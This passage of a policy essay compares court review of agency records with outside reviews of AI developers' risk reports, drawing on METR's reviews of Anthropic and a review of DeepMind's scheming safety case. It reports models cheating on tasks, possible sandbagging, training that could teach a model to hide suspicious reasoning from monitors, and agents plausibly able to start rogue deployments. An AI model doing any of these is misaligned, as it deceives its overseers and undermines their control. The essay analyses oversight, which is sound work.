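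The duty is mainly to provide information rather than documents. A public body does not normally have to hand over its documents unless the court orders it to, so an English challenger may see fewer of them than an American one. But in *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), Lord Bingham said that a body relying on an important document should ordinarily produce the document itself, because even a careful summary can distort it.

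The duty of candour brings out missing material only if the public body is honest and knows what is in its files. In 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, was seizing mobile phones from migrants who crossed the English Channel in small boats. When some of them sued, the Home Office first denied having a blanket policy of seizing phones. It later admitted the policy and its failure of candour, and in 2022 the High Court ruled the policy unlawful.

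### What METR asked Anthropic for

AI developers have no such duty to their external reviewers, but METR tried to obtain something similar by agreement when it reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful action, such as corrupting safety research, that a model takes on its own initiative and that contributes to a later catastrophe.

The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from August 2025 onward Anthropic gave METR the full draft, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a finding that Opus 4 had not crossed a company threshold for autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model.

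METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared any information it had that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. METR could not publish the answers, but it followed up on five points.

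| METR's question | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| How accurate were the systems that monitored the model? | It shared evidence |
| What was the "deceptive AI" persona in early versions, and how did staff deal with it? | It shared evidence |
| How much more effective computing power went into newer models? | It explained some of its method and later gave more detail, but METR could not verify the estimates |
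| How far had training put pressure on the model's written reasoning? | It investigated and corrected its first answer |
| Had any employee blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it? | It said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage |

The fourth question mattered most. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text. On the checklist, Anthropic had called the amount of this training pressure negligible. After METR asked for details, the company found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. The people who gave the first answer apparently did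 not know the facts, so a duty of candour alone would not have revealed them.

Many of METR's other objections led to changes too. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

The second report covered Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March 2026, says that METR asked about more than two dozen points. Anthropic had scanned the simulated tasks used in training for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic review to check that these did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed had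 been flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. But some of what Anthropic had told METR privately never entered the report, and METR did not assess whether each item belonged there. METR's own review disclosed only part of this private information.

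These answers completed the record, since Anthropic already had the information. METR also supplemented the record with its own tests. While measuring the length of tasks the model could handle, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. A developer cannot leave out evidence that the reviewer produces. Brandon would let courts accept some new evidence more readily when the public had no chance to comment before an agency decided. By that reasoning, reviewers should be free to add their own evidence about AI models, since developers rarely invite public comment before a release.

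When METR announced the first review, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review." It had planned to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, whose account matched the answers. If one relevant employee in ten knew of a false answer, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 90% chance of missing it. METR would need 22 such interviews for a 90% chance of finding someone who knew. Anthropic could also veto publication of the March review, a power that METR hopes to limit to redactions in future.

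### Reviewing DeepMind from the outside

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) had access to far less information for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise relied on public documents.

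The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used test results to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

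Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers using it search each step for "defeaters," doubts that could overturn the conclusion, and the case succeeds only if no credible defeater remains. They first read the paper separately to avoid influencing one another. Later they mapped ways the model could cause harm and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

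Some of the problems the team found were missing definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the team adopted its own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths from a single incident. The paper covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The team also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as research.

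DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers also disputed this argument, citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update released without any stealth crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other main example, a 2012 coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because the firm lost just over $460 million, less than half of the team's own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, but someone could presumably have made the same changes on purpose.

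The reviewers judged that the evidence from DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

The team could find undefined terms and weak inferences by reading a public document, but it had no way to discover an unreported test. When it looked for standard engineering records, such as a log of known hazards, it could only write that it did not have them "if the associated artifacts exist." METR, however, could ask Anthropic whether something existed and sometimes got an answer.

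Barrett and colleagues' list of what developers should give reviewers includes the decision that the safety case supports, the exact version of the model, the full design of each test, and how the developer chose the passing score. It also includes sample logs, examples of failures and near-misses, and a statement of what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Of these items, a curated record is most likely to lack the failures and near-misses.

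### Should reviewers presume that a developer's record is complete?

One reason to presume that a developer's record is complete is that review takes time. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's work for a single round of review of one published argument, and a reviewer who demanded proof that every file was complete might never finish. Developers can also earn some trust by their conduct. Anthropic corrected an answer that had made its model look safer, and told METR about a flawed test that METR might not have discovered. DeepMind published an argument detailed enough for outsiders to criticize closely. Treating such companies with suspicion could lead them to share less, and Barrett's team worried that their own criticism might have that effect.

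The case against extending the legal presumption to private developers is that the reasons for it don't carry over to them. Judges defer to officials partly because close inquiry into their motives intrudes on another branch of government, which is not a concern with a company. An agency official also certifies the record, and a judge who stops believing the certificate can order the agency to produce more. Unlike a challenger in court, METR could ask for anything without first proving a gap, but it could not compel an answer. Developers also gain commercially from a favorable review. The pressure to leave things out will probably be greatest when a model is most dangerous, so a developer's good behavior in reviews of low-risk models may be a poor guide to how it will behave then.

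The stronger argument against the presumption of regularity applies even when a developer's staff are honest. The presumption assumes both that people tell the truth and that they have found everything relevant. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure suggests that the second assumption can fail even when the first holds. A reviewer can reasonably assume that staff are honest unless there are signs otherwise, but should not infer that the record is complete. To judge whether it is complete, the reviewer needs specific answers to specific questions and a way to check some of them. If Heron's makers were asked only about finished tests, they could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the attack exercise they abandoned on its second day.

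## Redacted and confidential evidence

If a reviewer asked Heron's makers directly about abandoned exercises, the makers might answer honestly but forbid the reviewer to publish the answer. Or they might confirm that an exercise took place but refuse to hand over its results. In both cases the developer openly withholds something, usually for a stated reason such as protecting trade secrets.

The harm that redaction or confidentiality does to a review depends on who can still see the evidence. Sometimes nobody outside the organization knows the evidence exists, sometimes a reviewer knows about it but cannot read it, and sometimes a reviewer has read it but may not show it to the public. American courts have a different procedure for each problem.

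### Logs, private inspection and protective orders

A privilege log lists the documents a party is withholding, normally with the date, author, recipients and subject of each one and the legal ground for withholding it. A challenger who reads the log can learn of documents it didn't know existed, without seeing their contents.

The D.C. Circuit explained why challengers need such a list in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government refused and described the documents only in general terms. The court said that Vaughn could hardly argue about documents he had never seen, and that judges could not be expected to search through so many without help. It required the government to index the documents and justify each refusal. People who sue under the Freedom of Information Act still get this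 list, but under the *Blue Mountains* ruling most challengers in record review do not.

If the challenger knows about a document but cannot see it, the judge can read it privately (*in camera* inspection) and decide whether the claim of secrecy is valid. The trial judge in the DACA case did this and rejected many of the government's claims. But the judge hears only one side's account of the document, and could easily miss a problem that an engineer working for the challenger might notice at once, such as a test that used the wrong equipment.

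A protective order lets the challenger's side read confidential material but forbids sharing it. Courts rely heavily on these orders when a company loses a federal contract and sues, because the agency's record contains the winning bidder's prices and technical plans, which the loser would want. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims typically lets the loser's outside lawyers and experts read the material if they play no part in the company's competitive decisions. They may not tell their client what they read. The judge later publishes an opinion with the secrets removed, and can punish anyone who leaks them.

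These contract cases are a form of record review, and they show that an opponent can examine the evidence even when it contains commercial secrets. External reviewers of AI developers often sign contracts that work a little like a protective order. The main difference is that the developer, rather than a judge, usually decides what must stay secret.

### The power-line studies

In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), an agency tried to rely on its staff's studies while withholding parts of them. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted rules in 2004 for sending broadband internet over power lines. Power lines leak radio signals, and the League, which represents amateur radio operators, feared interference. The Commission relied partly on field tests by its own engineers. It released their studies only after adopting the rules, with parts blacked out, and argued that those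 parts were internal staff views on which it had not relied.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the League. It reasoned that the redacted parts might have contained contrary evidence or explained weaknesses in the engineers' methods, and it knew of no precedent that let an agency "cherry-pick" a study. It sent the rules back and told the Commission to release the unredacted studies for public comment. Judge David Tatel added that the court could not properly review "the whole record" while part of it was missing. Judge Brett Kavanaugh accepted this part of the result because of precedent, but he doubted that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish their studies. The Commission released the studies in 2009 and, after taking comments, kept most of its rules in 2011.

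In *Oceana*, the same court later let an agency withhold internal papers without listing them. The two rulings are compatible because the power-line studies contained scientific data that the Commission had used to support its rules. An agency can keep its staff's advice private, but once it offers a study as evidence, it has to let the public read the rest of it.

No comparable rule applies when an external reviewer publishes a conclusion about an AI developer. The reviewer may have to either publish a conclusion without the best evidence for it or publish no conclusion.

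### METR's estimate and the evidence behind it

METR faced this choice in late 2026, after eleven weeks of unusually deep access to Anthropic's data and staff. It wanted to know how much faster the company had become at improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

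The main evidence that METR could publish was a composite score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

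The published scores are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold one. METR also based its judgment on other evidence, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below draws on Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts of the assessment and adds one check that METR never finished.

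| Evidence | Did METR see it? | What could METR tell the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Yes | Its analysis of how fast the composite score grew |
| Interviews and informal polls of staff | Yes | Some of the answers |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | Yes | That it saw them |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Yes | That it saw them |
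| Details of bottlenecks that might slow research | Yes | Its general conclusion, without the details |
| Details of forecasts | Yes | That it saw them |
| How Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety | METR reached no conclusion | That Anthropic dropped the planned check midway |

METR's own table works like a privilege log, but improves on one because the descriptions came from a reviewer who had read the redacted material. In court, the party that withholds a document also describes it, so a misleading description may go unnoticed. METR wrote that it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

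The redacted analysis of bottlenecks is probably the most serious loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Whether it keeps speeding up depends largely on bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power or the time that large experiments take. Readers have METR's conclusion but cannot check the analysis behind it.

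Mowshowitz also thinks METR was hinting that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden evidence raised METR's estimate, lowered it or mainly made METR more confident.

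Nothing public suggests that Anthropic redacted evidence because it was embarrassing, and the company let METR publish its main conclusions, including the uncomfortable ones. But redacting whatever is commercially valuable can still distort the public record. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with past dealings, who said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Progress in algorithms is an example, since competitors and safety reviewers would want to know about it for much the same reason.

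Heavy redaction can also result from good access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review, although it had the right to redact any part or veto publication. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's later team saw much more, so it had more confidential material to leave out. Counting redactions would therefore make the earlier review look more open, even though its reviewers had less access.

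Reports sometimes leave out evidence without a redaction to show readers that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but that report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more.

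Redaction does not always affect a report's conclusions much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can do little to test such a statement, but a redacted report is far more useful with one than without.

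### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A reviewer can learn more by reading both the public and private versions of a document, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

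Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate what one leading indicator implied for the speed of research, and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to rule out a true figure above 2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's estimate was 1.95, with errors that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 45%. If Anthropic lowered the estimate to 1.8 to allow for its suspicion that it was too high, the chance would still be about 31%. Almost any realistic margin of error would leave a substantial chance that the true figure was above 2.

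The difference mattered for the company's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

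METR's November figure of about two does not by itself prove the August statement wrong, because METR and Anthropic made different comparisons. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would have been without AI. METR compared progress in the models with progress before October 2025, and some of that change may have had nothing to do with AI. The private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, is stronger evidence against the public wording.

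Ordinary readers could not have noticed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of what it knew. METR could test that assumption on at least one sentence. It had compared versions before, in 2025, when Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's first sabotage report. The public learned about the factor of two nearly three months after the public report came out, and only because METR had read the private report and Anthropic did not redact the comparison.

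### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's November assessment. He asked for the unredacted assessment, or some other access to the missing material, by December 4. He also asked Anthropic to explain the basis for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

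Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the full report or the missing information. She gave the same reason for all the redactions, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

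Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title, with a narrower request for the unredacted report on a confidential basis by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. No reply from Anthropic had appeared by December 5.

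White's reason is a weak ground for refusing the second request, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models and Anthropic had already shown the material to METR. White also did not explain why one general reason covered every redaction, which was half of what Byrne had first asked.

Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks a protective order, but the law protects members of Parliament who publish documents in their official work. In 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. White did not raise this concern in her letter, and Anthropic could address it by letting members read the report in a supervised room without keeping a copy. Byrne has so far only made a request, although Commons committees have formal power to demand documents. Parliament has few practical ways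 to punish a company that refuses.

### What the state laws let developers redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers fairly wide discretion over what to withhold from the documents it requires them to publish, such as a report when they release a new frontier model. They may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of any redaction and its justification, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

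New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule, after revisions in 2026 that brought the Act close to California's law. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws require something like a privilege log, so outsiders can tell that material has been withheld, at least when a developer removes it from a document it has to publish. The laws are less help to a reader who doubts the developer's reasons, because the developer decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and no judge or independent reviewer routinely compares the redacted version with the original. California's attorney general can sue over violations, but would first need some reason to suspect one.

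These rules do not cover the redactions in METR's assessment, because METR published the assessment and neither law required it. Even if the California rule had applied, White's one-sentence explanation might have satisfied it, since the law sets no standard for how specific a justification must be.

### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, such as working methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, including details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

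In the November assessment, the commercial and safety reasons for redaction are hard to separate. Publishing the techniques that made Anthropic faster could make its competitors faster too, which would also be a safety problem if AI progress is already dangerously fast. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly on this ground, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. The argument is strongest for descriptions of techniques. A figure for how quickly algorithms had improved would help a competitor much less, though it might reveal that a certain kind of research was working. The public does not know how much of the redacted material describes techniques and how much consists of such figures.

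The same argument also favors the company's profits, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether safety is the real reason. One way to tell is to ask whether the company would show the evidence to people who could not use it to compete. A company worried only about speeding up its rivals would have little reason to refuse, provided it trusted those people to keep the material secret. Byrne asks Anthropic this question directly in the second letter.

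Secrecy does more harm in a young field than in an established one. Financial auditors check private accounts against detailed standards, so investors can often trust the result without seeing the invoices. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no such standards, and that researchers cannot develop them if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own view and wrote in September, before the assessment appeared. The assessment supports her point, because METR's published estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on assumptions that fit the data about equally well. Outside statisticians might well have had something to add if they could have seen the withheld evidence.

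When the evidence is hidden, readers also have to judge the reviewer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work but received free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong, but readers would have less need to consider it if they could examine the evidence themselves.

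Letting a second reviewer see the confidential evidence would partly make up for readers being unable to check it themselves. Suppose a reader gives even odds that Anthropic's progress has sped up sharply, and expects a reviewer with full access to reach the right answer 80% of the time. If METR reports a sharp acceleration, the reader should believe it with 80% confidence. If a second reviewer agrees, and the two make mistakes independently, that confidence should rise to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. In practice their mistakes would overlap because both would be reading Anthropic's data. If they always made the same mistakes, the reader's confidence should stay at 80%.

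Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Reuters found that AI companies were already worried about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and had discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Courts that handle contract disputes face the same risk, so they admit only a few outsiders, under strict terms that a judge can enforce.

Anthropic could also explain its redactions one by one, as Byrne first asked, without showing the underlying evidence to anyone new. The explanations might give competitors a few hints, and some would have to be vague. But METR, which has read the redacted passages, could say whether each explanation was accurate.

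## Deference and the consequences of a poor record

METR read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it had no power to make Anthropic explain the redactions or to block a release supported by inadequate evidence. Courts have more power over agencies, because a judge can demand an agency's reasons and cancel a decision that lacks good ones. But judges must defer to agencies by letting a reasonable decision stand even if they would have decided differently.

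### The seatbelt rule in *State Farm*

Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) is the leading statement of how closely a court should review an agency's decision. A 1977 federal rule would have required new cars to protect people in the front seats automatically, with either airbags or seatbelts that closed by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. NHTSA dropped the rule in 1981, before it took effect. The agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives at a cost of about $1 billion.

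Insurers sued. White called the court's review "narrow," but wrote that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." An agency can fail this test by relying on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting its own evidence, or giving an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise. White kept to the *Chenery* rule, but let judges uphold a poorly explained decision if the agency's reasoning is still reasonably clear.

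All nine justices ruled against NHTSA because it had not considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts would not work. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, NHTSA ignored the "critical difference" between detachable automatic belts and ordinary ones. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it.

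Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, describes this as a demanding version of a duty that courts have applied for over a century. It can be both demanding and narrow, because the justices read the agency's reasoning closely but did not decide whether cars should have airbags.

In *State Farm*, some of the best evidence against NHTSA came from the agency itself, which had reported in July 1980 that automatic protection in all cars would save about 9,000 more lives a year. NHTSA had issued around 60 public notices on the subject, so it could hardly leave its earlier views out of the record.

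A private developer has more control over what a reviewer sees than an agency does. Heron's release committee relied on a repeat test that used 12 machines instead of 30, and it never answered the memo from the engineer who objected. If the memo were in the record, a judge would probably find that the committee had ignored an important part of the problem. The judge would uphold the release if the record contained only the scores, which show one successful break-in against a limit of two.

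White also required an agency that reverses its policy to explain itself more fully than an agency that never acted. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI developers have weakened their safety frameworks without a clear explanation. An agency that did this would risk losing in court.

### Sending a decision back or setting it aside

A court that finds a decision arbitrary can set it aside, so that it no longer has legal effect, and remand it to the agency. The agency may reach the same result with better reasons, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after *Chenery*. In NHTSA's case, the Department of Transportation instead restored the requirement for automatic protection in 1984, starting with the 1987 model year, unless enough states passed seatbelt laws.

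Sometimes a court remands a decision but leaves it in force while the agency tries again. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The court considers how serious the flaw is, including whether the agency can probably fix it, and how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause. The commission had not adequately explained why it exempted some license holders from fees but not others. The judges thought it might be able to explain this, and canceling the fees would have forced it to refund money that it might never recover, so they left the fees in place. Some judges object to this practice because the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" arbitrary decisions and does not mention leaving them in force.

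If a court had the same powers over Heron, it would have reason to leave the model available while the developer repeated the break-in test with 30 machines. The developer could perhaps do that within days, and withdrawing the model would disrupt customers who had built products on it. But if the engineer was right, attackers could use the model during those days, a much worse risk than a few months of disputed fees. If the developer had let the public download the model, setting the release aside would achieve little, because nobody could recall the copies.

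### Should a reviewer have to stay within the record?

There are good arguments for confining a court to the agency's record, and they apply to AI developers to different degrees.

NHTSA's engineers knew far more about car crashes than the justices did, and an AI developer likewise knows its own model better than any outsider. But external reviewers are often specialists too, and they cannot make full use of their expertise if they can read only the developer's file. METR's questions about training pressure, for example, led Anthropic to correct its own answer. In its review of Anthropic's February report, however, METR did not look deeply into whether automated AI research would give early warning of automation in weapons research or hacking, because it lacked expertise in those fields. Adding a biologist and a security expert to the team would be a better remedy than deferring to Anthropic,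 which would leave the claim unchecked.

Review also has to end, because an agency would never finish anything if each new piece of evidence could reopen a case. AI reviewers are under strong pressure to finish because models change so fast. METR took 52 days from the official start of that review to finish its two versions, and the review covered only one section of one report. A closing date for evidence lets a reviewer finish, and METR used one for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. But a reviewer can have a closing date without the developer choosing what the reviewer sees before then.

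Reading a file also costs less than collecting new evidence. The savings matter a great deal to an agency that handles a million small claims, but much less when one decision could cause enormous harm. A deeper review of a model that cost $1 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Cost is a better reason to limit reviews of minor updates than reviews of a company's most capable model.

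In court, the challenger must show that an agency's decision was arbitrary, but the agency must supply the reasons for it and loses if they are inadequate. If reviewers treated AI developers this way, developers would have to justify the risk, and skipping an important test would count against a company without the reviewer having to run the test. In its May review, METR instead used outside evidence to agree with a conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported. METR wrote that without that evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have given some issues its most severe rating if the answers were not good enough.

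But this argument holds only if a weak record looks weak, and it may not if the developer has left out failed tests. A fairer rule would limit the developer to the evidence it had when it made its decision and let the reviewer look for more. The developer should then have a chance to respond to whatever the reviewer finds, as Anthropic could when METR sent it drafts.

### Vetoes and silent exits

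External reviewers can ask for evidence and publish criticism, but their contracts usually limit both. METR's May review went through a publication check under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact sensitive information, though METR could say that information had been redacted. Anthropic used neither power. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing.

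The *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May, had different terms. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored such models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which private information it could disclose. The public report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

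The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was better than giving them a veto, but they could still avoid bad publicity. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could read METR's private findings and then withdraw without anyone announcing that it had taken part.

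Readers cannot infer much from a company's absence. Suppose METR invited 100 companies to such an exercise, 50 declined, and 10 of the other 50 left after seeing bad findings. Sixty companies would be missing from the public report, only one in six of them because of bad findings. The published results would still look better than they should, because they would omit the ten bad ones. These numbers are invented, and nothing public suggests that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but the terms would have kept readers from finding out if one had.

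The companies could also redact or anonymize private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers where. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment. It rarely pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

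Later terms did not steadily improve. METR had hoped to limit companies to redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

A developer's own institutions can also affect whether a review happens. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report said that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, could request an external review of the report but had not done so. METR reviewed parts of it anyway. A trust that is independent of management could be useful if it requests reviews that management does not want.

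### Which reviews now have legal consequences?

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside review, but they differ greatly in what happens to a developer that does badly. The table shows four arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who picks the reviewer? | Who picks the evidence? | What can follow a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission | The developer at first, but the Commission can demand more | An order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and a fine |
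| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | The developer | The evaluators run tests, using access that the developer provides | The Commission can use its powers under the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits required from January 1, 2028 | The developer | The developer holds it, but the auditor can have whatever is reasonably necessary | Partial publication, and a civil penalty if the developer broke the law |
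| White House Accord | Voluntary, with a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire an auditor | The developer | The Accord sets no rule | A committee of the company's board is supposed to see that the problem is fixed |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a reviewer a court's powers. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incomplete or misleading information. A company that left a failed test out of its answer could therefore be fined for the omission as well as for the underlying problem. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models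 released before August 2025 into compliance.

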